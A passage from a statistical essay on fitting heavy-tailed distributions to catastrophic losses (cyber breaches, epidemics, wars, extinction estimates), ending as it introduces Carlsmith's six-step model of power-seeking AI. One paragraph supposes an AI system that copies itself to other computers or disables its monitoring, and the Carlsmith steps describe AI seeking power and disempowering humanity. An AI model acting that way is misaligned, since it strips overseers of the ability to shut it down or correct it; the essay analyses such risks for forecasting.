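where σ sets the scale and γ the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with index α = 1/γ. If γ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if γ is negative, losses have a maximum at u − σ/γ. When σ equals γu, the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto, (x/u)^(−α).

A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves few losses to fit. Wheatley and colleagues raised the threshold until their estimates stopped changing much. Malavasi and colleagues used the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalised Pareto distribution. This rule favours low thresholds in small samples because tests rarely reject anything there, and it kept all 57 losses in the IT configuration error category.

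The Hill estimator is the simplest way to estimate the tail index. It takes the k largest losses, X₍₁₎ to X₍ₖ₎, and compares them with the next largest:

1/α̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i from 1 to k.

The formula works because the logarithm of a Pareto variable, measured from the threshold, has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Suppose the five largest losses are $12, $15, $20, $40 and $150 million and the sixth is $10 million. The logarithms of the five losses' ratios to the sixth average 1.08, so the estimated index is 0.93. Without the $150 million loss, the estimate would be 1.50. One event can therefore determine whether the estimated mean is finite. The next section covers how wide the confidence interval for an index should be.

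### From the threshold to a $10 billion loss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded losses exceed $10 million, and the tail above that level is Pareto. The chance that a new loss exceeds $10 billion, a thousand times the threshold, is

0.05 × 1,000^(−α).

The share of losses above $10 billion is 0.000005% with an index of 2 and about 0.0025%, or 500 times as much, with an index of 1.1. If 100 losses occur each year, a loss that large would occur on average once every 200,000 years with the first index and once every 400 years with the second.

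The next table adds two alternatives to the Pareto, a lognormal and a truncated power law. The lognormal has the same 5% chance of a loss above $10 million as the Pareto, and a Hill estimate from its top 5% would also be 1.1. The truncated power law multiplies the Pareto density with index 1.1 by e^(−x/L), where L is $1 billion.

| Tail above $10 million | Chance of more than $100 million | Chance of more than $1 billion | Chance of more than $10 billion |
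|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 2 | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0.000005% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 0.40% | 0.03% | 0.0025% |
| Lognormal | 0.34% | 0.008% | 0.00007% |
| Truncated power law | 0.31% | 0.005% | 1 in 9 billion |

In a sample of 1,000 losses, the last three curves predict 4.0, 3.4 and 3.1 losses above $100 million. No test could tell the curves apart on that evidence, yet the probabilities they give for a loss above $10 billion differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

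The analyst can also fix the probability and calculate the size of the loss. The loss with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded is 10 × 500^(1/α) million dollars, which is $224 million if the index α is 2 and $2.8 billion if it is 1.1.

The scale parameter σ also matters, though less. With an index of 2, quadrupling σ from the value that gives an ordinary Pareto multiplies the probability in the far tail by 16.

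### Data breaches and cyber losses

Most published fits to cyber losses give a tail index below 1, which would make the mean loss infinite. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data is lost in one incident. Their data covered 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021).

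Maillart and Sornette also proposed an explanation for the low index. The sizes of organisations have a tail index of about 1, a regularity known as Zipf's law, and the largest losses grow as organisation size to the power 1.3. By the rule for changing units, the losses should have an index of about 1/1.3, or 0.77. An explanation like this gives some reason to extrapolate, but only up to the size of the largest organisation.

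Wheatley and colleagues later fitted the sizes of 619 breaches reported from 2007 to April 2015. The tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail was getting fatter. They also found evidence of a maximum breach size. A generalised Pareto fitted to the logarithms of the 50 largest breaches had a clearly negative γ and implied a maximum of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half over the next five years.

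The maximum breach size grew much faster. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that breaches of more than 1 billion records had already occurred, and puts the maximum in the tens of billions. Wheatley and colleagues' estimated maximum had stayed close to the largest breaches in their data, which they took as a sign that breaches had already reached the limit. Their estimate proved a poor guide to how much criminals could steal once more data was online. The 2019 study also found that a lognormal and a truncated Pareto distribution fitted recent hacks equally well.

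Dollar losses are harder to study because few companies disclose them. Malavasi and colleagues started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, collected by the data company Advisen, and could use only 3,792 of them (about 3%). More than 80% of the events in the full dataset were in the United States. The researchers' Hill estimates were mostly below 0.5 for every type of cyber risk and every industry, and they concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

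That conclusion is doubtful because the estimates came from many thresholds, and low thresholds can make a thinner tail look fat. The malicious data breaches in this dataset had a mean loss of $24.9 million and a median of $0.53 million. A lognormal distribution fitted to those two values has a finite mean, but its Hill estimate would be 0.45 from the top half of losses, 0.86 from the top 5%, 1.06 from the top 1%, and 1.30 from the top 0.1%. If the estimate keeps rising with the threshold, the tail may not be a power law.

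In the 2024 chapter *Cyber Risk*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund avoided choosing a threshold by modelling the largest loss in each country and year. They used the generalised extreme value distribution, which extreme value theory gives for maxima. For 2021, they estimated a median yearly maximum of $141 million and a one-in-ten-years loss of $2.5 billion. If the fitted distribution starts at zero, these figures imply a tail index of roughly 0.66.

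The losses include only the direct costs that companies reported, such as fines and repairs. In about 90% of the cases checked, the company's market value fell by more than the reported loss. The fit also covers only countries with more than ten incidents a year.

### Cyber catastrophes with many victims

The records discussed so far mostly describe harm to one organisation at a time. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied events that hit several at once, which are closer to what a failure in a widely used AI system might cause. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of the grouped claims by hand and found four errors.

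Because many claims were still open and policies have limits, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. They then tested the power law in three steps:

1. Fit a power law and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions.
2. Simulate many datasets from the fitted curve, refit each one and measure its gap in the same way.
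3. Calculate the share of simulated gaps that are larger than the real one, and treat a share above 10% as consistent with a power law.

The share was 52%, so the data are consistent with a power law. They are also consistent with a lognormal and a truncated power law, which both fitted slightly better on average, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues continued with the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

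The paper's exponent of 1.74 is for the density, which falls one power faster than the exceedance probability. The tail index is therefore 0.74, and events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer. (The paper's equation has 10^−1.74, but its result matches 10^−0.74.) The fit implies an infinite mean, but a reader who mistook 1.74 for the tail index would think the mean was finite.

To extrapolate, the researchers refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. The largest event in the record was the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit.

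| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation across resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

Henderson and colleagues assigned MOVEit a generously rounded loss of $2 billion, and so expect a $200 billion event about once every 206 years. They consider this reassuring for insurers because natural disasters have caused losses of that size more often.

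Very costly events appear more often in the historical record than the fitted tail predicts. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, an event ten times as costly should occur about once in 28 years, but a separate list of cyber catastrophes contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. The researchers reply that most of the losses on that list occurred before 2005, and that the number of victims is only loosely related to cost. Both points are fair, but the second also weakens the $200 billion estimate, because if costs grow more slowly than the number of victims, a loss 100 times larger requires far more than 100 times as many victims.

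A published power law can have weaker support than it appears to, as in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). The paper reports an exponent of about 1.33 for losses from cryptocurrency systems and presents a p-value below 0.001 as support, but in a test of fit, a p-value that low normally counts against the curve. The data also leave out more than $70 billion in failures that an emergency intervention could not have stopped, such as the collapse of the exchange FTX. That suits the paper's question about interventions, but a fit that excludes the largest losses can't describe the tail of all cryptocurrency losses.

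### AI incidents and models of AI loss

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a sound tail fit for the harm caused by AI incidents. Public incident databases rely heavily on news reports and rarely measure harm in a common unit, so an analyst would struggle with the first two steps of the procedure. Existing work on AI losses either takes its tail from other sources or measures something other than harm.

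*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closest to a fitted tail. It fits distributions to the severity of errors made by 21 language models with public weights. The best fit for 13 of them was a stretched exponential, with exceedance probability exp(−(x/s)^c) and c below 1, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. A truncated power law was best for four models and an exponential for the other four. However, severity is a score with eight positive levels, and the researchers acknowledge that no such scale can establish a fat tail. The score also doesn't measure damage. An answer with the highest score might do none, or a great deal if a hospital relied on it.

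*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting from the loss distribution of a similar system without AI. In its example, a warehouse replaces mechanical picking equipment with AI-driven robots. The analyst draws losses from the old system's distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a generalised Pareto with probability ε. The generalised Pareto supplies almost all of the mixture's far tail. The paper suggests that experts choose ε and the shape of the generalised Pareto until data on AI failures become available. Raising ε from 0.1% to 1% makes extreme failures ten times as likely. Changing the tail index from 2 to 1.1 could make them 500 times as likely, as in the worked example. The mixture is useful for stating assumptions clearly, but the probability it gives to a disaster comes from the experts' judgement.

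*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models insurance for AI agents and uses its data more cautiously. The researchers used a public collection of security incidents to check that their categories of loss, such as exposed secrets and disrupted operations, occur in practice, and known software failures to check that their range of losses was plausible. They explicitly declined to estimate how often AI agents would lead to claims.

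Commercial modellers are also at an early stage. In September 2026, CyberCube (2026), a firm that analyses cyber risk for insurers, announced six families of AI loss events and a framework for assessing them. A shared classification like this could help insurers record comparable events, which they would need to fit a tail later.

### Wars, terrorism, epidemics and natural disasters

Without a record of AI disasters, a forecaster might use a tail fitted to data on other causes of mass harm. The table gives published estimates of these tails, converted to tail indices where researchers reported the exponent of the density.

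| Record | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Deaths in wars, 1816–1980, relative to population | 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the method |
| Victims of terrorist attacks | 1.4 overall, between about 0.75 and 1.75 at different times |
| Deaths in pandemics | below 1 |
| Losses from earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

The two figures for wars come from the same data. Roberts and Turcotte obtained 0.4, and the physicist Mark Newman obtained 0.8 with a maximum likelihood method, which is generally more reliable. A war a thousand times deadlier is 16 times rarer if the index is 0.4 and 250 times rarer if it is 0.8.

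Clauset, Young and Gleditsch based their terrorism estimate on more than 13,000 attacks, compared with 118 wars in the other dataset. Their estimate still changed over time, which shows that a large sample doesn't guarantee a stable tail. The pandemic estimate comes from a 2020 paper by Cirillo and Taleb. Taleb and colleagues use its result to argue that pandemics threaten human survival. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites the earthquake range and lists other cases in which an infinite-mean model fitted better than a finite-mean one. It cautions that nobody can be certain that such a model generated any real dataset.

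Even natural hazards with long records often depart from a pure power law. Corral and González fitted several distributions to geological and weather data. They confirmed an untruncated power law for meteor fireballs and Californian earthquakes, but a truncated power law fitted tropical cyclones better, and a truncated lognormal fitted wildfires.

None of these classes is an obvious match for AI. A pandemic spreads from person to person and a software failure spreads through shared systems, so both can grow multiplicatively, but the limits to their growth differ. A forecaster who borrows a tail index from these classes should therefore try several and treat the range of results as part of the uncertainty.

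### Extinction estimates from conflict deaths

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* shows how much an extrapolated probability can depend on such choices. It analyses the share of the world's population killed in conflicts in each of the 601 years from 1400 to 2000. The highest annual share was 0.99%, so extinction would be about 100 times the largest observation.

The analyst first fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10% of years and used each to calculate the yearly chance that conflict kills everyone. The median result was effectively zero, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. A Pareto also gave effectively zero, while a generalised Pareto gave 0.035%.

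A 5% yearly chance of extinction conflicts with history, because humanity would almost certainly not have survived all 601 years. At the generalised Pareto's estimate of 0.035%, the chance of surviving them would have been 81%, so humanity's survival is only weak evidence against that estimate.

Because the results varied so much, the analyst put more weight on a second method, which fitted Pareto distributions to smaller and smaller parts of the tail. The next table shows three of these fits. The implied tail index is the value that connects the share of years used to the extinction estimate.

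| Share of years used | Lowest share of population killed | Implied tail index | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.8% | 0.034% | 1.0 | about 0.012% |
| 22% | 0.1% | 1.4 | about 0.001% |
| 5.3% (32 years) | about 0.6% | 4.4 | 9 in a trillion |

The estimate falls by a factor of more than ten million from the first row to the last. The analyst prefers the last row because the far tail is the most relevant part, and considers 32 years a sufficient sample. On this view, extinction through conflict is astronomically unlikely unless there is extraordinary evidence about new weapons.

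The general advice to focus on the far tail is sound, but these 32 years can't support so small a number. Deaths in those years ranged from about 0.6% to 0.99% of the population, less than a factor of two, and the fit extends their slope over a factor of 100. The analyst says the slope is steep because deaths can't exceed the population. That limit is a thousand times higher than the 0.1% level where the slope steepens, so it is unlikely to be the cause.

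The highest values also depend on a correction for missing records. The analyst assumed that the sources captured only 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, so deaths recorded around 1630 are multiplied by about 12. These percentages came from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and described them as little better than a wild guess. The correction moves the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648. Many of the 32 years may then belong to one long war, and if so they are far from independent.

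Using a year as the unit also thins the tail. A war that kills 5% of humanity evenly over ten years appears as ten entries of 0.5%, none of which would be in the top 32. An analysis of whole wars would count it as one event five times larger than the worst year in this record.

The record is informative about conflicts like those it contains. In the corrected data, conflict killed at least 0.1% of the world's population in 22% of years. The same data produce estimates of the yearly probability of extinction that range from zero to 5%, and the choice among them depends on assumptions about events 100 times larger than any observed.

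### The cap set by world population

The simplest correction for a Pareto that extends beyond the world's population, used in an earlier example, counts every outcome above that cap as the death of everyone. For a Pareto with minimum m, index α (other than 1) and cap H, the mean is then

m · (1 + ((H/m)^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α)).

This is finite for any index, because the sum over doublings in size that makes the Pareto's mean infinite now stops at H. Another correction removes the probability above the cap and scales up the rest so the total is still 1. The two corrections give different probabilities of extinction. The table applies them to wars that kill at least 1 million people, with a cap of 8 billion and the two indices fitted to wars.

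| Tail index | Mean deaths, excess counted at the cap | Chance that everyone dies | Mean deaths, excess removed | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 million | 0.08% | 20 million | zero |
| 0.4 | 366 million | 2.7% | 150 million | zero |

The first correction treats all the probability that the Pareto places above 8 billion deaths as the probability of extinction. The second gives extinction zero probability, but still allows for the death of nearly everyone. An analyst can also taper the tail, which *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* describes as attaching a thin-tailed distribution at some distant point. The result then depends on where the taper starts.

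The assumed maximum affects the average size of a data breach, as it did the average number of deaths. In one of their simpler models, Wheatley and colleagues combined an index of 0.47 with a maximum of 152 million records, which gave an average large breach of 3.1 million records. With the same index and a maximum of 10 billion, the average would have been 29 million.

World population is a much firmer limit than the size of the largest database, but the shape of the tail just below it is uncertain. A disaster that killed 90% of people might leave survivors in remote places that it could not easily reach, or it might destroy the food supply and kill most of the rest. The first possibility calls for a tail that thins out before the limit, and the second for extra probability at the limit itself. We can't tell which is more likely from records of past wars and epidemics, because none of them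 killed close to 90% of people.

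## How far a small sample can fix a tail

Many published tail indices are estimated from a few dozen large events. A different sample of the same size from the same process could have given a quite different index, and the effect of that difference grows as an analyst extrapolates to larger events.

### Sampling error in the tail index

The Hill estimator averages k logarithms, which for a Pareto tail follow an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution equals its mean, so the average has a relative error of 1/√k. The estimated index has about the same relative error, so its standard error is roughly

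α/√k.

With 25 tail observations and an estimated tail index of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% range is about 0.9 to 2.1. The mean is infinite at the bottom of that range, while both the mean and the variance are finite at the top.

The chance that a loss above the threshold is more than a thousand times the threshold is 1,000^(−α). This is about 1 in 500 if the index α is 0.9 and 1 in 2 million if it is 2.1, so the two chances differ by a factor of about 4,000. The chances of exceeding ten times the threshold differ by a factor of only about 16. The table gives the ranges for other sample sizes, all with an estimated index of 1.5.

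| Events above the threshold | 95% range for the index | Ratio of highest to lowest probability at 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 to 2.4 | about 250,000 |
| 25 | 0.9 to 2.1 | about 4,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1.8 | about 60 |
| 400 | 1.35 to 1.65 | about 8 |

Reducing the ratio to 10 takes about 310 tail events. If the tail is the top 5% of losses, the full record must contain about 6,200 losses. Engelke and colleagues point out that the effective sample size is the number of losses above the threshold, so adding small losses to the record doesn't help.

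These ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the events are independent and that the tail is exactly Pareto above a threshold chosen in advance.

### Two readings of 72 epidemics

The fatter-than-usual tail reported for pandemics was estimated from 25 epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 and estimated a shape γ of 1.62, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62.

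The standard error of γ was 0.52. This is larger than the Hill formula gives, because estimating the scale as well raises the standard error to (1 + γ)/√k. The 95% range for γ is 0.60 to 2.64, so the index could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.67. The best estimate implies an infinite mean, but the data don't rule out a finite one.

Cirillo and Taleb also made 10,000 copies of the data, altering every death toll at random by up to 20% in each, and kept finding an index below 1. The result is robust to moderate errors in the recorded tolls. The test doesn't measure sampling error, since every copy contains the same epidemics.

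*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the record and got an index of 0.34 from the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths. The formula α/√k gives this estimate a standard error of 0.05. The two published estimates come from the same data but differ by more than five times that amount, so the choice of threshold and curve adds uncertainty that the standard error leaves out.

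A lognormal distribution also fitted all 72 epidemics well. Corral simulated samples from it and found that the diagnostics used by Cirillo and Taleb could not distinguish the simulated samples from the real record. The chance that an epidemic in this class kills more than 1 billion people is 1.7% under Corral's fitted power law, 0.4% under the fitted generalised Pareto and 0.25% under the fitted lognormal.

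### Sample averages and the largest event so far

Averages are even harder to estimate than tail indices. With a thin tail, the error of a sample average shrinks with the square root of the sample size n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With a Pareto tail whose index α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only as n^(−(1 − 1/α)). Halving it takes eight times as much data if the index is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much if it is 1.1.

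A sample can give a poor estimate of a heavy-tailed distribution's mean because much of that mean comes from events too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and an index of 1.1, so that the true mean is $11 million. In a typical sample of 1,000 losses, the largest is about $745 million. Losses above that size contribute 52% of the true mean, so the sample average is usually much too low, though a single enormous loss occasionally makes it much too high.

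The problem remains even when the variance is finite. Corral's lognormal has a finite variance and implies a mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, but the average in the record is 4.9 million.

An empirical distribution, which gives each past event equal weight, puts zero probability on anything larger than the largest event so far. Yet if the next event comes from the same process as the previous n, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of setting a new record. For the 72 epidemics, the next one in the class has a 1.4% chance of killing more people than the Black Death. With a tail index of 0.62, half of all record-breaking epidemics would be at least three times as deadly as the previous record. Resampling the data can't produce a new record, because it only draws from past events.

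### Years without a disaster

For many kinds of AI disaster, there are no events to fit at all. If a disaster has the same independent chance p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten years without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 26% a year. For longer event-free records, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of years, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 years and bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Counting months instead of years doesn't help, because 120 months without an event give a bound of 2.5% a month, which is again 26% a year.

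The bound is the highest plausible chance given the record, and the true chance could be far lower. It also assumes that the chance stays constant, which is doubtful if AI systems become more capable or more widely used every year.

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the record, and produces a single probability for the coming year. The usual prior for p is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After n clean years, the chance of a disaster in the next year is

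a/(a + b + n).

The table applies five priors to the same ten clean years.

| Prior (a, b) | Chance in a year, before the record | Chance next year, after the record | 95th percentile for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 8.3% | 24% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 1, 9 | 10% | 5.0% | 15% |
| 1, 99 | 1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 1, 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Statisticians often use either of the top two priors in the table to represent ignorance, but the resulting answers differ by almost a factor of two. Across the whole table, the probability for next year varies by a factor of more than 80. An analyst who starts at 1% or 0.1% ends with almost the same probability, so the answer comes largely from the prior.

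Forecasters can calculate how much the record shifts the odds between two risk estimates, whatever their priors. Ten years without a disaster multiply the odds of a 1% yearly chance, relative to a 10% one, by (0.99/0.90)¹⁰, or 2.6. They multiply the odds of a 0.1% chance, relative to a 1% one, by only 1.09. A decade without a disaster is therefore modest evidence against very high risk and almost no evidence about which low figure is right. Reporting these factors lets readers combine the record with their own priors.

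### Models trained without extremes

The same arithmetic applies to machine-learning models trained on past data. If an extreme event has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each training example, a set of 51 independent examples has a 95% chance of containing none. In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) prove a limit on what many models can learn from such a set.

Their theorem covers models that, when trained without extremes, make a smaller total error on ordinary inputs than on extreme ones, with each error weighted by how often its input occurs. Let E be the weighted error on extreme inputs and C, which is below 1, the ratio of the ordinary error to the extreme one. The gap between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes is then at least

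(1 − C) · |E|.

The gap, E, is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a system's response is 100 in 0.1% of cases and near 1 otherwise, and the model predicts 1 every time. E is then 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. An average error that small could look excellent in testing, even though the model assigns zero probability to a response above 50.

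The theorem follows partly from its definition, which assumes that the model does worse on extremes. But this assumption is realistic for flexible models. Engelke and colleagues report that AI weather models generalise to record-breaking weather less well than physical models do.

Chang and Sapsis propose adding outside information by training the model to fit the data while keeping its outputs close to an assumed distribution that includes extremes. In one test, the 100 training points were all away from a peak in the true function. An ordinary model missed the peak, while theirs produced high values about as often as it should. Across 20 training runs, however, it put the peak in widely different places. In a rainfall test, it also generated an extreme where none had occurred.

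In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the true distribution of outcomes, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a guessed one. Like the Bayesian prior, the assumed distribution provides the tail missing from the data.

### The Taleb–Ioannidis exchange

In June 2020, Nassim Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis debated how far anyone could forecast the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), they posted opposing essays at the same time and then wrote papers that took account of each other's arguments.

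Taleb and colleagues argue that a single forecast is useless for a fat-tailed variable. They suggest treating any variable with a tail index up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice, because its sample mean is too unstable. On this view, comparing one forecast with one death toll proves little, whether the forecast was right or wrong.

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) agree that forecasts had failed, but mostly blame poor data and bad assumptions. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the month after the US state of Georgia reopened, but 896 occurred. They recommend forecasting a whole distribution and revising it as data arrive. They add that serious modellers never summarised skewed distributions with one number.

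The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues replied that the problem was worse, because a distribution built from observed outcomes lacks the part of the tail that matters most.

The criticism of single-number forecasts is strongest when the number is a mean. A forecaster can estimate a median from a moderate sample, but the median is the wrong number for someone preparing for the worst case.

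#### Can the tail index be learned?

Taleb and colleagues argue that knowledge is still possible under fat tails, because estimates of the tail index have thin-tailed errors and so converge fairly quickly, even when averages never do. The standard-error formula α/√k supports this, since it applies even when the mean is infinite.

A fairly good estimate of the tail index can still give a very poor estimate of an extreme probability, because the index is an exponent. The claim that pandemics have a tail index below 1 is stronger than the standard error from 25 epidemics supports.

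#### Missing outbreaks

Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are the most noticed outbreaks in history and that the sample has "astounding selection bias". Thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without entering the record. The earliest sub-Saharan African epidemic in the data is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. In the journal version of their paper, they argue that filling in the middle of the distribution would make the tail look less heavy.

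Taleb and colleagues answer that extreme value theory deliberately focuses on large events. They also drew random groups of 30 epidemics from the 72 and found that the estimated index stayed below 1.

The objection matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose the record is missing 10,000 outbreaks that each killed between 1,000 and 200,000 people. The share of outbreaks that kill more than 200,000 would fall from 35% to 0.25%, which matters greatly to someone judging a newly detected outbreak. But the record would still contain 25 epidemics above that size in about 2,450 years, or roughly one a century, and the tail index above 200,000 deaths would not change.

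Large epidemics missing from the record are a more serious problem for the index. Corral notes that the list has only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and about one every two years after 2000. He attributes most of this variation to gaps in the record, which he points out resampling can't correct. When he used only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, the index was almost the same, but he warns that this may only mean that both datasets are similarly incomplete.

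#### Learning about the current event

The two sides also disagree about how forecasts should change as evidence on a particular disease accumulates. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that extreme value theory is useful early in an outbreak, but argue that forecasters should abandon implausible extremes once they have measured how lethal the disease is and who is at risk. Taleb and colleagues reply that this evidence may change the expected scale but not the tail properties.

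That reply is too strong for a single outbreak. If researchers establish that a disease kills 0.5% of the people it infects, infecting everyone once would kill about 40 million, and larger death tolls in the historical tail would no longer be relevant unless the disease mutated or medical care collapsed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) allows for such an exception where there is "some real reason" to set general statistics aside. But the measurement would not reduce the risk from the next disease, which is the risk that the historical record describes.

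### When the largest events have a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the largest events arise in the same way as the smaller ones. The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon kings" for extreme events that arise from a different mechanism and so don't follow the same distribution as the rest.

A rare, separate process can account for most of the chance of an extreme loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 losses, a Pareto tail with an index of 2 gave a 0.000005% chance that a loss exceeds $10 billion. Suppose that one incident in 10,000 sets off a different process that always causes a loss above $10 billion. The true chance is then about 0.01%, or 2,000 times the fitted one. There is a 90% chance that the process doesn't appear in a record of 1,000 incidents, in which case testing the fitted curve against that record wouldn't reveal the error. Collecting more ordinary losses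 would make the estimated index more precise but still wouldn't reveal it. The analyst would need about 30,000 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing the process at least once.

The mechanism can also change over time. Taleb and colleagues cite a model by Bar-Yam in which growing long-distance transport eventually makes global extinction certain. They conclude that past intervals between pandemics are a poor guide to current risk. This is a good reason to worry about modern pandemics, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that tail properties stay the same. It also weakens their argument, because most of the epidemics they used to estimate the tail index occurred when people travelled much more slowly.

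For AI, the relevant change could be in people's ability to intervene. Suppose most losses so far have been small because staff could switch off the system in almost every incident. A tail fitted to those incidents would be little use for estimating the damage from a system that could copy itself to other computers or disable its monitoring, because staff could no longer limit losses by switching it off. A change can also make the tail thinner, for example if companies learn to isolate faulty systems faster.

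Anyone can propose an unseen mechanism, and it is hard to rule out using a record that doesn't contain it. But the possibility alone doesn't justify any particular probability. In the example above, the assumed figure of one in 10,000 determined the answer. A forecaster who relies on a new mechanism needs other evidence for it, such as experiments showing that a system can carry out the steps the mechanism requires.

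### Pooling, physical limits and near misses

Combining related records can reduce sampling error. If three types of incident each have 25 tail events and share the same tail index, pooling them cuts the standard error of its estimate from 0.30 to 0.17. The factor of 4,000 at a thousand times the threshold then falls to about 110.

Different types of disaster rarely share exactly the same index, though. A hierarchical model, which Ioannidis and colleagues recommend for epidemics, treats the indices as related but not identical. Suppose the indices of similar risks average 1.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.4. With no data on the new risk, its index has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 1.8, wider than the range from 25 events of its own. If those 25 events give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3, combining the two sources gives 1.3 with a standard error of

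1/√(1/0.3² + 1/0.4²) = 0.24.

The uncertainty at a thousand times the threshold falls to a factor of about 660, but this improvement depends on the analyst's judgement about which risks are similar.

Physical limits help more with averages than with extreme probabilities. Cirillo and Taleb allow for world population by transforming each death toll Y into

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lowest toll considered and H the population. Z has no upper limit, so they can fit an unbounded tail to it and then convert the result back. The transformation hardly affects the data: as Corral calculates, even the Black Death's toll changes by less than 1%. But it makes the mean finite. For epidemics above the threshold of 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimate a mean of 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record.

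Suppose that 25 disasters have each killed more than 1 million people and their estimated tail index is 1.5. If every outcome above 8 billion deaths counts as 8 billion, the mean death toll is 15.6 million with an index of 0.9 and 1.9 million with an index of 2.1. These means differ by a factor of eight, whereas without the cap the first would be infinite. The chance that such a disaster kills everyone still ranges from 1 in 3,300 with an index of 0.9 to 1 in 157 million with an index of 2.1.

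Counting near misses, events in which one remaining safeguard prevented a disaster, enlarges the sample but does not by itself tighten the bound on the yearly chance of disaster. Suppose there were 20 near misses in ten years and none became a disaster. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a near miss escalates is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. At two near misses a year, the yearly bound is 26%, the same as the bound from ten years without a disaster.

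Near misses become useful when there is separate evidence about how often the safeguard fails. If it failed in 10 of 500 independent tests, its failure rate is about 2%, with a 95% range of 1% to 3.7%. Two near misses a year would imply a yearly chance of disaster of about 4%, with a range of 2% to 7% if the rate of near misses is known. This is a much better estimate than the clean record can provide, but only if the safeguard works as well in a real emergency as in the tests. The fault that causes a near miss might also disable the safeguard, in which case the true chance would be higher.

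## Deriving a catastrophe probability from uncertain steps

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is, so many forecasters describe a path to catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The result can change more than tenfold depending on which type of average they report and whether the uncertain probabilities tend to be high or low together.

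### Carlsmith's six steps

The usual model for this method is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It covers the period to 2070 and has six steps:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
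4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The probability of the whole path is

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ · p₆,

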